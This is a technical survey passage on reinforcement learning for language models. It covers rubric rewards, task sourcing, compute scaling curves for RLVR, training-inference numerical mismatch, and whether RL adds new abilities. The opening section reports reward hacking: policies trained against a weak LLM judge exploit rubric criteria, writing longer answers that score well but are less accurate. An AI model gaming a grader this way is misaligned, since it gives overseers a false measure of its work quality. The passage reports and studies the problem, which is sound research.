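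*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to worry about using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It compares policies trained with GPT-4o-mini and with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. At regular intervals in training, three frontier models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical prompts, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other was still improving when training ended.

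Using a better judge doesn't correct a bad rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the judge preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should mention, so the trained model wrote longer answers that mentioned more. Mahmoud and colleagues found that these answers were less accurate and less concise.

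This is also overoptimisation, with the rubric as the proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which a mixture of the two did better than either alone.

### Where the tasks come from

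The web contains few hard tasks that come with a check, so developers have to build them.

Old software projects are one source of checkable tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept those that came with tests, where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%. Another method, SWE-smith, produces more tasks by putting bugs into working code.

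These filters confirm that the original programmer's solution passes, but not that other correct solutions pass or that wrong ones fail. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, also takes its tasks from the history of real projects, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If SWE-rebench had the same share of broken tasks, it would have about 6,400 of them.

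Tasks that involve using a computer need an environment as well as a check. Kourabi and Patel report that more than 35 companies now sell environments and that a copy of a single website often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. In medicine, law and finance, developers hire professionals to design tasks, write solutions and specify how to grade them.

A developer can reuse an environment for later models, but its tasks stop being useful once a model solves them every time. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Replacement tasks have to be harder, and fewer people can write them or notice when their checks are wrong.

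## Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards: performance against compute

A developer with a reliable checker and enough problems can run RLVR for as long as the budget lasts. Several groups have measured how much extra compute improves scores when each rollout is a single answer, mostly in mathematics. In one study scores level off, in another they follow a power law, and in others they rise linearly with the logarithm of compute or training steps. Much of the difference comes from how long each group trained and what it changed during training.

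### A run of 100,000 GPU-hours

The most thorough evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used over 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance changes with compute. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, scoring it by the share of correct attempts.

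Most of the compute goes into producing answers. In a typical run, 64 GPUs wrote answers and 16 updated the model. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) divides the total number of answers into three factors:

answers = problems per step × answers per problem × steps.

Khatri and colleagues' standard run used 48 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, or 768 answers per step. Varying the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, with that total fixed, made little difference to the curve. Their longest run took 7,400 steps with 2,048 answers in each. If it used 16 answers per problem, it went through the full set of problems about 18 times.

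The sigmoid forecast for the second half of this run was accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the curve was already nearly flat. With the fitted values (a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1.70), the run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second 50,000 GPU-hours therefore added about 5% of the gain, or only about 3 points even if the model had started from a score of zero. A forecast of no further improvement would also have been nearly right.

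The forecast for Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, was a slightly harder test. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and then trained to 45,000. Between those two points, the fitted curve rises from 90% to 98% of the total gain, and the scores again stayed close to it.

### What raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe much like GRPO, without a KL penalty. They changed one part at a time, usually training each version for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and estimated each version's performance ceiling from its curve of performance against compute.

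The choice of loss made a large difference. In their setup, the GPUs that write answers use slightly older parameters than the GPUs that update the model. The loss corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio

ρ = π_train / π_gen,

where π_train is the token's probability under the model being updated and π_gen is its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO and DAPO limit this ratio. Once ρ exceeds about 1.2 or 1.3, a token in a correct answer stops contributing to the update. CISPO, a loss from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the weight instead, so the token still contributes. GSPO, from the developers of Qwen, uses one ratio for the whole answer.

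CISPO and GSPO had much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the exact limit, while CISPO gave similar results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO sometimes collapsed in the middle of a run, and on Scout, restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't help.

Numerical precision mattered just as much. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer, which computes the token probabilities, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

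Other choices mostly affected speed. Three ways of normalising the advantages gave similar results. Penalising long answers worked no better than ending the reasoning with a fixed phrase. The model learned faster with a streaming setup because fewer machines sat idle. In this setup, the GPUs that generate answers switch to new parameters as soon as the parameters are ready, even halfway through an answer.

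Some choices are harder to classify. In the researchers' first experiments, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the performance ceiling, but their abstract lists this kind of curriculum among the choices that mainly affect efficiency.

The next experiment explains why. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time and trained each version for up to 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within 0.02 of one another, which is the margin of error, so even DAPO's loss and the less precise last layer made no clear difference. The choices did affect how quickly performance rose with compute. With the ceilings set equal, the exponent was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO, so going from 50% to 90% of the total gain takes 3.0 times as much compute with CISPO and 3.5 times with DAPO.

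So the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 doesn't show how much 32-bit precision helps in general. Khatri and colleagues think the extra precision helps GRPO-style losses most, because numerical errors destabilise them more easily. Their original recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers hit the length limit. A ceiling fitted to a run close to breaking down probably reflects the instability as much as any limit on what the model can learn. They still recommend the extra precision, partly because removing it did hurt Scout.

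Larger changes to the ScaleRL recipe had clearer effects on the ceiling.

| Version of ScaleRL | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 768 answers per step, up to 14,000 tokens each | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 512 answers per step | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 answers per step | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |
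| Coding problems added (mathematics score) | 0.595 | 2,896 |

Larger batches raised the ceiling but moved the midpoint much later, a trade-off similar to that of longer answers. Scout had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and passed that model's best score with a sixth of the compute.

These ceilings apply to problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. Almost all the evidence comes from mathematics, and each curve describes one starting model and one set of training data. Khatri and colleagues didn't test whether the same curves hold for multi-turn tasks.

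### When the two engines disagree

The last layer's precision matters because RLVR usually runs the same model in two programs. An inference engine generates the answers quickly, and a training engine computes the updates. Both load the same parameters, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two engines give the same token slightly different probabilities. The engines use different low-level code, add numbers in different orders and sometimes use different levels of precision.

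The order matters because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But if the computer first adds the two 4s to get 8, then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

As a result, the training engine's probabilities for an answer that the current model has just written differ from the ones used to generate it, as if a different model had written it. The ratio ρ should be exactly 1 for every token, but it isn't. If it were 1.001 for each of 10,000 tokens, the two engines' probabilities for the whole answer would differ by a factor of about 22,000. If the errors were the same size but random in sign, they would largely cancel, and the probabilities would typically differ by only about 10%. Correcting the ratio one token at a time doesn't account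 for how likely each engine was to produce the text before that token.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of the network, called experts, for each token. Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1, for example, chooses 8 of 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts it chooses, so the two engines run different computations.

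*FP8-RL* (2026) describes several remedies for the mismatch. Developers can cap extreme ratios, record the inference engine's choice of experts and reuse it in training, or rewrite both engines to give identical results. They can also change the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant digits, and *FP8-RL* cites work in which using the more precise FP16 in both engines substantially reduced the mismatch.

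More precise arithmetic may not be enough for long runs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes during training and shrinks when the updates are smaller. The paper proposes halving the learning rate at intervals until it reaches a minimum.

A growing mismatch makes a large run especially hard to forecast, because a short test can end before the problem starts. Microsoft AI found that going back to a checkpoint from before a collapse often didn't work, because some of the damage was already in the parameters many steps before scores dropped.

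### Larger models and repeated problems

Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, ran each configuration three times, and tested the models on 500 held-out problems. Their power law for the failure rate L is

L = constant × X^(−k),

where X is either compute or the number of training problems, and k measures how quickly the model learns. If k were 0.1, for example, ten times as many problems would multiply the failure rate by 0.79, so it might fall from 60% to 48%.

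Larger models had a higher k as well as a better starting score, so they learned more from the same problems. The researchers described the effect of the number of parameters N with

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N).

Here K_max is the fastest possible rate of learning and N_0 is the model size at which the rate reaches half of K_max. If N_0 were 8 billion parameters, a model with 32 billion would reach 80% of K_max and one with 72 billion would reach 90%, so more than doubling the model's size would increase its rate of learning by only an eighth.

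Tan and colleagues fitted this formula to models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's rate of learning well. The same two formulas also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest Llama model solved only about 50% of the held-out problems, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model. The study includes only one Qwen model above 32 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about where the advantage of size ends. The researchers also ordered the problems from easy to hard, so a model that had seen more problems had also seen harder ones.

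Their test of repetition is more useful to a developer who has few training problems. If 25 passes through a small set work about as well as one pass through a large set, training on 2,000 problems can improve a model nearly as much as training on 50,000.

Repetition was much less useful for reward models, where Gao and colleagues saw no change from four passes through the same comparisons. This is probably because a comparison contains the same two answers every time, while in RLVR the policy writes new answers on each pass. The policy can still learn from a repeated problem if it gets some answers right and some wrong. Khatri and colleagues' longest run made 18 passes, which is within the range that Tan and colleagues found harmless.

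### Microsoft AI's science and mathematics run

Microsoft AI reports that the MAI-Thinking-1 specialist in science, mathematics and competitive programming improved log-linearly over thousands of training steps. The model began with no examples of written-out reasoning. Its training set had more than 5 million problems, with over 550,000 in the hardest portion. A separate collection provided 160,000 programming problems.

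Microsoft AI had enough problems to be selective. The policy first attempted each problem 16 times. If between 5% and 80% of those attempts were correct, it generated the full group of 128 answers. Training then used the group only if 10% to 80% of the answers were correct. This saved compute on problems that would have produced little or no update.

Microsoft AI also raised the maximum answer length in stages. It started with a limit of 8,000 tokens, because the model rarely needed more early in training, and doubled the limit until it reached 128,000.

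Several measures kept the run stable:

- Microsoft AI monitored entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy fell below a target, the loss allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, and when entropy rose above the target, it allowed smaller ones.
- Standard clipping leaves some ratios unlimited, such as when a token in a wrong answer has become much more likely. These occasionally caused enormous updates, so Microsoft AI capped every ratio at 50.
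- A small reward for reasoning in English discouraged the model from mixing languages, which tended to coincide with spikes in the mismatch between the two engines.
- Both engines used BF16, which gave a smaller mismatch than the lower-precision formats Microsoft AI tried, and the training engine reused the inference engine's choice of experts.

However, high entropy doesn't guarantee good results. Khatri and colleagues found nearly identical entropy in runs with 768 and 2,048 answers per step, but the 2,048-answer run did much better on outside tests.

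The run sometimes collapsed even with these measures in development. Microsoft AI then collected about a million successful answers from earlier in the run and used them for SFT on a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. That copy recovered most of what the old one had learned without its numerical damage, and reinforcement learning continued from there. Answers from a range of late checkpoints worked better than answers from the last checkpoint alone, possibly because they were more varied.

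Microsoft AI used the same method to move to newer base models as they became available. The curve therefore combines several base models, increasing answer lengths and a series of improvements to the algorithm. It is good evidence that a laboratory can keep improving a model with RLVR for thousands of steps, but much weaker evidence that one fixed recipe would have kept the same pace.

Microsoft AI merged the specialists and trained the resulting model further. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, which leaves at most three percentage points to gain, and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, a test of competitive programming.

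### Straight lines from Meta and Berkeley

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear gains, but they are hard to interpret because Meta measured compute in steps. Its training penalised long reasoning, and on tests such as AIME the model's answers first got longer, then much shorter, then longer again. The compute per step probably changed too, so the gains may not be log-linear in GPU-hours.

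Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the straight line against a sigmoid. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of their runs with and without coding problems, then continued training to step 350. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model whose training included coding problems levelled off, and the sigmoid better predicted its average score and its later mathematics scores.

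The two runs used the same base model, algorithm and number of steps. The main difference was the 5,000 coding problems, and adding them changed which curve gave the better forecast. The model trained on both subjects also improved faster at first, so it may simply have been further along a similar curve.

Fits to the first 200 steps did little to predict this. On LiveCodeBench, the sigmoid for the mathematics-only run had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours. The fitted data were nearly linear, so these values provide almost no information about the model's limits. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

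Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why both curves fit so well. In their simplified model, training makes the policy more likely to choose a strategy that works. They prove that a sigmoid and a straight line both approximate the resulting gains over a limited range, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square of the range. The proof assumes a single training problem, so it explains why the shapes are plausible but doesn't show where a real run will level off.

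### How far the curves conflict

| Run | Measure of investment | Changes to the recipe during the run | Reported shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | GPU-hours | None | Sigmoid |
| Tan and colleagues | FLOPs or problems | None | Power law |
| Microsoft AI | Steps | Base model, answer length and algorithm | Log-linear |
| Meta | Steps | None reported | Log-linear |
| Cheng and colleagues, mathematics | GPU-hours | None | Closer to log-linear |
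| Cheng and colleagues, mathematics and coding | GPU-hours | None | Closer to sigmoid |

The power law and the long sigmoid describe different parts of training. Khatri and colleagues usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits. For most of their smaller runs, that was about one pass through the problems, during which scores rose quickly and almost in a straight line. Tan and colleagues' main runs appear to cover roughly one pass through a similar number of problems. Their power law may well be accurate there, but its only ceiling is a perfect score. If extended to 18 passes, it would probably conflict with the plateau that Khatri and colleagues observed.

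Microsoft AI's straight line may also be consistent with that plateau. Longer answers and a better starting model both raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, and Microsoft AI introduced both during its run. Each change could have started a new rise in performance before the previous one levelled off, and a series of such rises can look like a straight line. This explanation fits the evidence, but testing it would take an equally long run with the base model and answer length held fixed.

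The disagreement between Cheng and colleagues' two runs is harder to explain by range, and it is a good reason not to expect one law for every task. Zheng and colleagues, who studied video games, also argue against assuming that scaling laws exist for every reinforcement learning environment. In Craftax, the best performance at each compute budget didn't follow a single log-linear law throughout training.

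With a fixed recipe, the useful range of compute may be narrow. With the exponents Khatri and colleagues fitted to their standard and large-batch runs, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes only 10 to 13 times as much compute. A laboratory that wants to spend a hundred times more on RLVR will probably also need longer answers, larger batches, a better base model or harder problems.

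## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 in two ways. The model may learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may more often produce solutions it used to produce only occasionally. Pretraining limits the second kind of improvement. If reinforcement learning does nothing else, a laboratory that wants to exceed that limit has to pretrain a better model.

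Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training, with k in the hundreds. Suppose a base model has a 0.02 probability of solving each problem in a test, and reinforcement learning raises that probability to 0.9 on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half. Pass@1 rises from 0.02 to 0.45, while pass@200 falls from about 0.98 to 0.5.

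| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far better than the base model when each question is asked only once. But with 256 attempts at each question, the base model could solve nearly all of them, while the trained model can solve only half.

### What hundreds of attempts measure

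Pass@k at large k is an imperfect measure of ability, partly because of lucky guesses. Someone choosing at random among four options would get 99% of questions right at least once in 16 attempts, so the measure means little on multiple-choice tests. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would get 64% of them right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A program is much less likely to pass a good set of tests by luck.

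Few users would pay for 256 attempts either, and without a checker they couldn't tell which one was right.

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it fails eight times out of eight, its true chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. After 256 failures the upper limit is 1.2%, and after 1,024 it is 0.29%. The meaning of "never solves" therefore depends on how many attempts a study allowed.

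### Base models that catch up

The main evidence that reinforcement learning does not add abilities comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Tsinghua University study. It compared models trained with RLVR to their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most were versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

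More training widened the gap. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Results differed little across six reinforcement learning algorithms. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its answers more varied, recovered only part of the lost coverage.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's.

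Their argument that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model is weaker. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over all the tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more likely solutions. But a few very unlikely tokens can barely change the average while making the whole solution far less likely. In a solution of 5,000 tokens, ten tokens with a probability of one in 1,000 each raise the perplexity by only 1.4%, but make the solution 10^30 times less likely. The comparison also covered only two problems.

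Yue and colleagues did find a method that widened coverage. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts they allowed. So their test can detect new abilities when a stronger model supplies them.

### Why coverage shrinks

Developers may be causing some of the loss by training on the wrong problems. They usually draw eight answers per problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that if one of the eight is right, the model would almost certainly solve that problem in 256 attempts. Further training on it can hardly raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, which can eliminate rare solutions to other problems.

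They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Tan and colleagues had found that 25 repetitions did little harm to accuracy, but this run suggests that repetition can still reduce coverage.

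Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. They also tried updating the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO provides no training signal in that case, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean, which made those answers less likely and others more likely. With this method, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

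Their final method concentrates on such problems. On three tests, it kept pass@256 at or barely above the base model's level. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. This is good evidence that coverage need not shrink, at least for one small model, but only slight evidence that it can grow.

### Whether longer training widens coverage

ProRL, a 2025 project, trained for much longer than usual and reported that coverage grew. Yue and colleagues had left that possibility open.

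Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models against the models they started from. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from completing an answer before the token limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model completed eight attempts and got all eight wrong, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

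Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed just five. In most of the others, the starting model found the answer when given more attempts. ProRL v2 was trained for 3,000 steps with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, and its entire gain on physics at that limit came from finishing more of its answers. Across the models, longer training was not associated with greater reach.

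The test was hard to pass. The 20 models came from only seven starting models, all of which had already learned long reasoning, so reinforcement learning had less to add. Physics made up very little of the reinforcement learning data for most of the 20. Yang's definition also excludes problems where the starting model never succeeded but ran out of tokens on some attempts. Counting those as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, and ProRL v2 accounts for two of the five confirmed cases. Longer training may therefore widen coverage a little, but the effect in physics and mathematics is much smaller than the rise in pass@1 suggests.

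### Gains from random rewards

Most of these results come from Qwen models, and the 2025 *Spurious Rewards* experiments suggest they may not carry over to other models. Gupta and Joshi report that training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the model must have improved by using something it already had. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

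One explanation researchers have proposed is that the limit on each update's size favors behaviors the model already has, in this case reasoning in computer code. Another is that the effect depends on how strong the model is, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

The third explanation is memorisation. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same sign of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, so the problem isn't limited to older Qwen models.

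Formatting may also matter. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base models' scores. A model that starts from an awkward prompt can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the expected way. The version of the model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions gained very little.

The starting model matters even outside Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two checkpoints of an OLMo model produced different results after training on identical answers with identical random rewards. Luck in which answers were rewarded cannot explain the difference.

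A gain by one Qwen model on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that RLVR taught the model anything, or that RLVR can't teach, since a model that has memorised the test has little left to learn from it. A convincing experiment needs a second model family and problems newer than the models.

### Two model families and 1,024 attempts

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues met the first of those conditions. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, and sampled 1,024 answers to every test question from each model before and after training. BoxNet, in the last two rows, is a set of 100 planning puzzles about moving boxes to their targets.

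| Test | Model | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen | 73.0%, 87.1% | 97.8%, 96.6% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma | 81.3%, 82.7% | 94.8%, 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7%, 33.5% | 90.0%, 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Gemma | 24.4%, 27.8% | 80.0%, 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0%, 24.0% | 76.7%, 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1%, 20.5% | 66.7%, 60.0% |
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8%, 9.9% | 34.0%, 51.0% |
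| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1%, 7.3% | 16.0%, 30.0% |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The AIME figures are weak evidence, though. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Successes that rare could be lucky guesses, and the change was not statistically significant.

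The rise on BoxNet is larger, and neither model had trained on such puzzles. When Qwen's training also included 5,000 coding problems, its coverage reached 67%. Gemma failed one puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it 749 times afterwards. In the two answers Cheng and colleagues compared, the earlier plan delivered one of three boxes and the later plan all three. Gemma may have learned to complete the task more than to plan, but it went from almost never solving the puzzle to usually solving it.

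Training can also make a model stop finding solutions it used to find often. One programming problem requires a method fast enough to handle up to 100,000 inputs. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after training on mathematics and code it never did, because every program it wrote was too slow.

Cheng and colleagues then compared how Qwen solved problems before and after training on mathematics. For each of 240 questions, they drew 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and had a language model group the answers by strategy. Searching through every case and simplifying the algebra, for example, count as different strategies. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16.

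That 12.7% is an upper limit on new strategies, and the true share is probably well below it. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. But some of the shifts were too large for this to explain fully. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later answers used binary search, a much faster method.

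### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified model of reasoning in which a policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the policy more likely to choose strategies that worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to similar new problems.

Suppose the base model tries strategy A on 60% of its attempts at a new problem, B on 30% and C on 10%, and that training has favored B and C equally. With a very small KL penalty, the model eventually drops A and keeps the ratio of B to C, so B rises to 75% and C to 25%. If only C works on the new problem, and the model always carries it out correctly, the success rate rises from 10% to 25%. If only A works, the rate falls from 60% to zero.

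The same process can widen coverage. If the favored strategies together make up 1% of the base model's attempts, one of them that it uses once in 10,000 attempts rises to once in 100. The chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts then increases from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the model has learned no new strategy.

So wider coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned a new way to reason. But the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't rule out that reinforcement learning sometimes adds new ones.

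Scaling curves don't show whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones either. Cheng and colleagues' curves forecast later mathematics scores fairly well, but the researchers derive both curves by assuming that the model gets better only at choosing strategies, not at carrying them out. We would therefore expect scores to rise smoothly even if the model were only choosing better.

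The curves suggest that limits in the base model's coverage don't explain why scores level off. For Qwen trained on mathematics and code, the fitted ceiling for pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 47%, but the base model had solved 90% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts.

### Problems that the base model almost never solves

Ordinary RLVR needs an occasional success to learn from, so the hardest problems are the best place to look for its limits. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports on 3,795 problems that a model failed in all of its first eight attempts. The model solved about 65% of them at least once later in training. This figure overstates the learning because it includes lucky successes. A model with a constant 5% chance of solving a problem would fail eight attempts in a row two times out of three, and would succeed at least once in 80 further attempts 98% of the time.

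Chess is a cleaner test because a program can check every move and researchers can control everything the model sees in pretraining. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. Pass@16 rose sharply for the smallest model and hardly changed for the larger ones.

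Adding a few solutions from a teacher can help reinforcement learning expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Plain RLVR lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The researchers then ran three rounds of a different method. In each round, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continued with GRPO. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The result supports combining imitation with reinforcement learning, but because a teacher supplied the missing solutions, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found them alone.

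The base model is also important in theoretical work. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses multi-step problems. If the base model rarely chooses the right step, training can reinforce an inferior method that sometimes reaches the right answer, and the model can get stuck with it.

### What remains of each position

Yue and colleagues' main finding, that most of the gain comes from using existing skills more reliably and that coverage often shrinks, has held up for standard RLVR in mathematics. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) add token-level evidence in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Starting the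 base model's answers with "Alright" and changing nothing else recovered 35%.

Their stronger claim, that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, has not held up as well. Cheng and colleagues' BoxNet results and Chen and colleagues' tracking of unsolved problems both include problems that the base models never solved in hundreds of attempts but that became solvable after training. The base models may have had some chance of solving them, but it was too small to observe or to be useful in practice.

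The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reliably combining old skills counts as one. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time solves the problem in 0.6% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60% of attempts, even though it has learned no new step.

For a laboratory deciding where to spend, the gap between what a model can do occasionally and what it does reliably matters more than whether RLVR is said to add abilities or bring them out. Yue and colleagues measured that gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1, and it stayed above 40 points for all six algorithms they tried. Even if RLVR only brought out existing abilities, it would have plenty of room for improvement on problems that the base model occasionally solves. On problems that the base model almost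 never solves, more of the same training is unlikely to help much, and a better base model or a teacher's solutions would probably help more. This evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly answering in a single turn. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and interaction with an environment might produce abilities that their experiments did not find.

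## Multi-turn reinforcement learning

Most measurements of RLVR come from models that answer each problem once. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the policy takes an action, receives the result and acts again, often hundreds of times before it gets a reward. Developers use this method to train agents, models that carry out tasks such as fixing software or searching the web. Long tasks are the main reason to expect the method to scale, because small gains in reliability matter more as the number of steps grows. They are also the main obstacle, because long rollouts take more compute and usually still end in a single reward.

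### From bug report to reward

Suppose a bug report says that a program drops the last row of every table it exports. A rollout might go like this:

1. The policy lists the project's files, and the environment returns their names.
2. It opens the export code, which contains a loop that stops one row early.
3. It edits the loop.
4. It runs the project's tests. The missing row is back, but a test with an empty table now fails.
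5. It revises the edit to handle empty tables.
6. It runs the tests again, and they all pass.
7. It writes a short summary without calling a tool, which ends the rollout.

Each action and the environment's response make up one turn. A grader then runs tests that were hidden from the policy. In Microsoft AI's training of MAI-Thinking-1, the tests that failed because of the bug must pass, and those that passed before must still pass. A rollout ends early if it exceeds a limit on turns, text or time.

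At each turn, the policy chooses an action based on the whole history, which includes the task, all earlier actions, and environment responses such as file contents and test results. The loss covers only the tokens that the policy wrote.
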